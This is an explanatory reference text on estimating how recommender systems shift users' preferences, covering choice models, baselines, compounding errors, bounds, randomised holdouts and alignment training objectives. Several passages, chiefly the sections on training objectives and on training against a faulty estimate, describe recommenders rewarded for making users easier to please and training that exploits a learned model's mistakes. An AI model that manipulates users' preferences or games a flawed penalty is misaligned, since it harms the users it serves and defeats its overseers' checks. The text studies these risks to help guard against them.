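Equal biases are unlikely when an app influences its users, because it can also change how they tap and rate. The biases would cancel if the app had no influence, but then there would be no effect to measure.

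*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) warns that when measurement error depends on who received the treatment, researchers can be badly wrong to expect it to make effects look smaller. They often treat measurement error as a minor problem because of that expectation. But even error unrelated to the treatment can inflate an estimate, especially in a small sample, according to work by Loken and Gelman cited in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026).

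### Predicting preferences under another recommender

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues that opened this reference also tested a way to predict the baseline from a company's own logs. It has five steps:

1. Assume that each user has a hidden internal state, which includes their preferences. The next state depends on the present one and on the menu the recommender has just shown.
2. Assume a choice model, so that a given preference and menu imply a probability for each choice.
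3. Train a neural network on logged menus and choices. The network reads a user's history and outputs a range of possible preferences, each with a probability. The choice model turns these into predicted choices from the next menu, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users chose. The network never sees a preference.
4. Simulate a different recommender. The new recommender supplies a menu, the network supplies a choice, and both become part of the history for the next round. Averaging many such runs gives the expected preferences at each later date.
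5. Compare the preferences under the recommender of interest with those under a baseline.

The comparison depends mostly on step 2. Carroll and colleagues defend this step by arguing that inferring preferences seems too difficult without it. A standard algorithm can learn the choice rule and the hidden changes together, but using it requires assuming that the changes follow a linear rule and that the analyst knows the number of hidden variables.

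The procedure predicts what would happen if existing users switched to a new recommender, but the old one has already influenced them. To estimate how their preferences would have developed without it, Carroll and colleagues train one network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices and another to simulate forwards from there. This loses information because the first network recovers only the initial preferences, not the rest of the users' internal state.

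### Choosing the baseline

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, so any later change counts as suspect. The other is how those preferences would have changed under a recommender that picks at random. They say the ideal baseline would be the preferences of someone who could see all the content and fully control how their own tastes developed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the random recommender is a substitute that at least has no strategy.

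The choice can change the answer considerably. Suppose the invented user's preference would have risen by 0.05 with no news app at all and by 0.12 with a random one. The measured rise of 0.2 then gives three different effects:

| Baseline | Change under the baseline | Estimated effect of the app |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preference in January | 0 | 0.20 |
| A news app that picks stories at random | 0.12 | 0.08 |
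| No news app | 0.05 | 0.15 |

All three are correct answers to different questions. A regulator deciding whether to allow the app might want the bottom row, while an engineer comparing ways to rank stories might want the middle one. The top row includes changes unrelated to the app, such as the effect of an election.

The January baseline has the advantage that somebody could have measured it, though companies may not keep the measurement. The news app that Park audited asked every new user about their interests, but later revisions overwrote the answers.

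### How the predictions compared with the truth

The simulated users' tastes were points on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the app to satisfy, and they chose most predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees. With a random recommender, most users' tastes drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed them towards 270 degrees, where users' choices were more predictable.

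The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten choices each, with 7,500 used for training. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random from menus that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, 80% of the time it showed the same even mixture as the random baseline. According to the appendix, neither rule selected content by predicting what the user would like. Logs from a real recommender would rarely contain such varied menus.

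Carroll and colleagues then trained two recommenders inside the learned model of users. The unpenalised one maximised long-run engagement. The penalised one also had to choose items that would suit the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could compare the model's scores with the true ones. Higher scores are better:

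| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Unpenalised, estimated | Unpenalised, true | Penalised, estimated | Penalised, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Those they started with | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Those they would have had under the random recommender | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Total | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

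The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one but understated the harm, estimating the gap between their totals at 8.0 points when it was 12.2. Its estimate for users' current preferences was nearly perfect. Almost nine-tenths of the error in the unpenalised total came from the row for the preferences users would have had under a random recommender, where the model gave a positive score and the true score was negative.

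In a separate test, the network that predicts those unobserved preferences also did somewhat worse than the others. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because it relies on an approximation of each user's starting point and has to predict changes under a recommender that did not produce the data.

### Errors that choice prediction cannot detect

Real companies can check predicted choices against actual ones, but they cannot check predicted preferences against true ones. Carroll and colleagues tested whether checking choices is enough by giving the network a wrong choice model that misdescribed how predictability varied with taste. The estimated preferences were still nearly as good as those from an ideal method that knew how users worked, although larger errors in the choice model made the estimates worse. The wrong model also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could use those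 prediction errors to find a better model.

That works only for mistakes that change the predicted choices. For example, the invented user's preference for politics may have risen by 0.2 by December, or it may have risen by 0.1 while a habit of tapping the word "politics" added another 0.1. Both accounts predict that the user will pick politics 55% of the time. A common measure of prediction error, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, is 0.688 for both, so a company that selects models by this measure has no reason to prefer either.

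The two accounts' predictions differ only where nothing cues the habit, such as on a menu without topic labels. There, the first account still predicts 55% and the second predicts 52.5%.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices. This caused no trouble in their simulation, where they restricted the network's outputs to a few smooth peaks on the circle and the true preferences fit that form well. Nobody knows whether real preferences have a similarly helpful form.

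### Working back to where a user started

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, prove that an analyst can sometimes recover a user's initial preferences even though every recommendation changes them. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length one, p and q, in a space whose dimensions might be politics, sport and culture. The user's liking for an item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the preferences become:

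new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one

Here η sets how easily the user changes. A user who likes the item moves towards it, and one who dislikes it moves away.

If the recommended items together cover every dimension, the user's reactions determine the initial preferences, at least among nearby possibilities. If the app recommends only pure politics stories, the reactions show how much the user liked politics at the start, but not how the rest of their taste was divided between sport and culture.

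The proof assumes that the analyst knows the rule of change, including η, and observes each reaction without error. Dean and Morgenstern leave the case with noise to future work. Their own formula indicates how serious noise could be for an analyst whose records begin late. If an app keeps recommending the same item to someone who likes it at least a little, their liking a after t recommendations satisfies:

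1/aₜ² − 1 = (1/a₀² − 1) ÷ (1 + η)²ᵗ

Suppose η is 0.1 and two readers start with likings of 0.2 and 0.8. After 50 recommendations, their likings are 0.999 and 1.000. A rating error of 0.01 would then hide the difference between their starting points.

The model also allows preferences to change only through recommendations. If the invented user became interested in politics because of an election, an analyst who used this rule would attribute the change to the app's stories and infer the wrong starting preference. Dean and Morgenstern mention internal preference change and behaviour that departs from true preferences as extensions.

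### Small mistakes about how people choose

All these methods need a model of how people act on their preferences, and every such model is at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preference. They prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

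The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. For any data and any assumed model, a person's true behaviour could differ arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred preference could still exceed half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct this case by distorting the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data. They think such a distortion is unlikely to happen by accident.

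The encouraging result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to preferences. Roughly, once a stronger preference has started to make an action less likely, an even stronger one never makes it more likely again. Then:

average squared error in the preference ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average mismatch

The mismatch is how much worse the assumed model predicts the person's choices than the true model does when both use the person's true preference. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the estimated preference moves away from its best value. A better model of people therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

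This guarantee is less reassuring when the effect is small. Suppose the invented user's preference rose by 0.1 and habit added 0.1, but the analyst's model leaves out habit. Given the true preference, the model predicts 52.5% for politics instead of 55%. The mismatch is only about 0.0012 and c is about 0.25, so the squared error is at most about 0.01 and the error at most about 0.1. The analyst does make an error of 0.1, reporting a rise of 0.2, which is twice the true rise.

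Hong and colleagues also tested their result on simulated biases and on people. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft, and they tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers tried to infer the landing pad's position from how people flew. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as they moved their model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way people played.

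The landing pad was one fixed quantity, and the theory assumes that the right model would identify the preference uniquely. On the news app, a model that includes both habit and preference may be entirely correct and still not let an analyst separate the two. Errors can also be large when the model assumes the wrong kind of bias. Chan and colleagues describe a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead and walks to the nearer of two rewards. An observer who assumes that this person only makes random errors concludes that the farther reward cannot be much better, although the person never saw it. An analyst could make the same mistake about a reader who never scrolls.

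### How errors build up

A baseline for a whole year takes many steps to simulate, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Suppose the model overstates the growth in a user's interest by 0.05 at every step. If a is the share of any existing error that carries over to the next step, then:

error after n steps = 0.05 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

| Share of the error carried forward | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
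|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 110% | 0.80 | 2.86 |

With 90% carried forward, the error levels off at 0.5. The bottom row could apply if liking an item makes a user like it more, as in the model by Dean and Morgenstern. A simulated user who starts out slightly too fond of politics would then enjoy the next politics story too much and become even fonder of it.

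Errors in random directions partly cancel. If each step added an independent random error with a typical size of 0.05 that carried forward in full, the typical error after ten steps would be about 0.16 instead of 0.5. But a wrong choice model tends to produce errors in the same direction at every step. If the network misclassifies a habit as a taste in January, it will probably do so in February too.

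Checking the model against the next click would reveal little of this, because an error of 0.05 in log-odds changes a predicted share near 50% by only about one percentage point.

### A range for the news app

The analyst can now put limits on the app's effect on the invented user. The measured rise is 0.2. Suppose that similar people in past election years became more interested in politics by anything from 0 to 0.3, measured in the same way. Habit may have added up to 0.1 to the app users' results. With 10,000 independent choices in each month, pooled from many users, random noise adds about 0.06 in either direction:

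| What the analyst allows for | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A baseline drift of 0 to 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Also a habit worth 0 to 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Also noise | −0.26 | 0.26 |

The uncertain baseline alone leaves the sign of the effect unknown. If the user would have drifted by 0.3 without the app, then the app held back the growth of their interest in politics. A critic who accuses the app of politicising its readers and a company that says it calms them could both cite the same 0.2 as evidence.

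More data would help much less than a better estimate of the baseline. If the company collected a hundred times as many choices, the range would shrink only from about 0.51 to 0.41. Learning the baseline drift exactly would shrink it by 0.3.

### Training objectives that need the baseline

Engineers who want a system to earn nothing for changing its users face the same problem, because the system's score may depend on preferences that nobody observed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They compare eight objectives for training an AI whose user may change:

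| Objective | How it judges the AI's actions | Does it need the unobserved baseline? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By what the person wants at each moment | No | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By what the person wants at the end | No | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | By what the person wanted at the start | No | Can lock people into old preferences |
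| Myopic reward | By the next step only | No | Allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one preference that the designer considers correct | No | Someone has to choose it |
| Natural-shifts reward | By what the person would have wanted without the AI | Yes | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | By what the person wants at each moment, but only if their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Yes | May permit almost nothing |
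| ParetoUD | By whether every preference the person could come to have favours the AI over inaction | Yes, to predict what inaction would lead to | May permit only inaction |

Avoiding the baseline does not stop an AI from influencing preferences. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preferences will encourage him, and so change what he wants. An AI that follows natural shifts in his preferences would do the same, because without the AI he would have kept the ambition and never acted on it.

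Dean and Morgenstern suggest a stricter use of initial preferences, in which the system is rewarded more the closer the user's preferences stay to their starting point. Recommending the item nearest to the user's taste shifts those preferences unless the item matches them exactly, because the user gradually moves towards it. They show that a carefully chosen random mixture of items can hold preferences roughly steady. The method requires knowing the initial preferences, and it would also resist changes that the user would have made without the app.

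The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues counts the effects of an action that do not pass through the user's preferences. They offer three ways to fill in the preferences that the action did not influence:

- A policy baseline simulates how preferences would develop under a default system that the designer trusts. This is the most principled option, but the designer needs a good simulation of the users and the system.
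- A state baseline applies a rule for how preferences usually develop, which requires knowing the usual course.
- A fixed baseline holds the preferences at their recorded value. It works best if people change little.

No experiment on real users can determine the objective more than one step ahead. Suppose a good recommendation makes a reader more loyal, and the designer is happy for the app to earn loyalty. A loyal reader visits more often, which brings more clicks but also changes the reader's tastes. To score the recommendation, the designer has to combine the clicks of a reader who visits often with the tastes the same reader would have had after visiting less. An experimenter can't make the same reader do both. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simulation can supply the combination if the designer accepts further assumptions, and that milder assumptions may sometimes give limits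 on it.

An inaccurate baseline does not restore the incentive to manipulate as long as the preferences it fills in do not depend on the system's action, because the system then gains nothing by changing the real ones. In the simulated recommender, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two.

The system may still take advantage of changes it did not seek. In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. If the agent's score assumes that the person stays on the path, the agent has no reason to push them in, so it takes the long way round. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. Likewise, a recommender that accidentally made a reader more interested in politics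 would cater to that new interest. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm.

### Training against a faulty estimate

A wrong baseline can lead a system to shift users' preferences to match it. Suppose a company penalises its recommender for moving users away from their predicted baseline. The model predicts that users would have drifted towards politics by 0.3, but they would not have drifted at all. A recommender that moves them by 0.3 avoids the penalty, while one that leaves them alone is penalised, so the penalty encourages the manipulation it was meant to prevent.

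Selecting a system by its estimated preference shift adds to the problem, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate recommenders that would all shift preferences by 0.3, and each estimate has an independent random error with a typical size of 0.1. The lowest estimate will, on average, be about 0.05. If the company chooses that recommender, users' preferences will still shift by 0.3. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 possibilities, and favours any whose harm is missing from the model's estimates.

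The results of Carroll and colleagues show a sign of this. They also trained a penalised recommender directly on the simulated users, and its true total was higher than that of the one trained inside the learned model, 16.05 against 15.52. The learned model's estimates reversed that order, at 14.87 against 15.15. The difference is small and could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if training had exploited some of the model's mistakes.

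A company can reduce the danger by evaluating the finished recommender with data and models that were not used to train it. If the training and evaluation models both leave out habit, they will still make the same mistake, so the evaluation should also include a different kind of test, such as unlabelled probe menus.

### Randomised holdouts

A randomised holdout is a group of people chosen at random who either do not get the system or get a stated substitute. Their preferences at the end of the year give the average baseline without any simulation. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) notes that holdout data show directly what users do when nobody recommends anything, yet companies rarely use these data to build recommenders. One obstacle is a mismatch in attribution windows, the periods within which a company credits an action to a recommendation. Ignoring the mismatch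 would make the estimated effects invalid.

If the holdout for the invented app moves towards politics by 0.1 during the year, subtracting this from 0.2 gives an average effect of 0.1. If the holdout supplies as many choices as the app's users, the range allowing for noise is about 0.02 to 0.18. A habit effect of up to 0.1 could lower the bottom of that range to −0.08. The holdout has halved the uncertainty, but the average effect could still be positive or negative, because random assignment does not remove differential error.

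The result is also an average, so a holdout cannot show what a particular reader would have wanted. Half the users could have moved 0.4 towards politics and the other half 0.2 away from it.

New users make the best holdout because earlier recommendations can still affect what long-standing users do. In the X experiment, people kept following the same accounts after the algorithm was switched off. Earlier activity may also still affect the recommender. The formal model in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how a temporary campaign generates feedback that alters recommendations after the campaign has ended. A company that switches off a feature for a week and treats the following week as normal could therefore have the wrong baseline.

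A company that will not withhold its system from anyone can still record alternatives to what the system shows. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes logging, beside each item shown, another item the system could have shown and the relative probability of the two. Researchers can then estimate some average effects even if unrecorded factors influenced both the users' preferences and the items on offer. For a language model, they can calculate the relative probability from the probabilities of the words it generates. But the method compares one item with another, so it does not provide the baseline for preference change, which is a whole year without the system.

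### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Bounds include every effect consistent with the data and with stated limits on the errors, as in the table that ended with −0.26 to 0.26. They don't require a single best guess, but the limits need evidence. Without a limit on habit, an analyst cannot rule out any effect, while assuming a limit of 0.01 without evidence produces a narrow range that means little. A test with and without topic labels could justify the limit on habit, and a holdout could replace the limits on baseline drift.

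According to *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021), Imai and Yamamoto derived the separate bounds needed for mistakes about who received the treatment. On the news app, these mistakes would include counting people in the holdout as untreated when they had read the same feed on a partner's phone.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how large a measurement error would have to be to produce the observed result on its own. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* does this with ratios. Suppose the app's users pick politics 55% of the time in December and the holdout picks it 52.5% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. If the app had not changed anyone's preference, measurement error would have to account for the whole difference. Using the app would have to make people with the same true preference at least 1.05 times as likely to pick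 politics.

A habit of tapping familiar labels could easily do that, so this result is fragile. If the shares had been 73% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.46, and an analyst could more reasonably doubt that habit explained the whole difference. The calculation does not estimate how strong the habit is, but the company could test this by removing the labels for a random half of each group and checking whether the app's users change their choices more than the holdout does.
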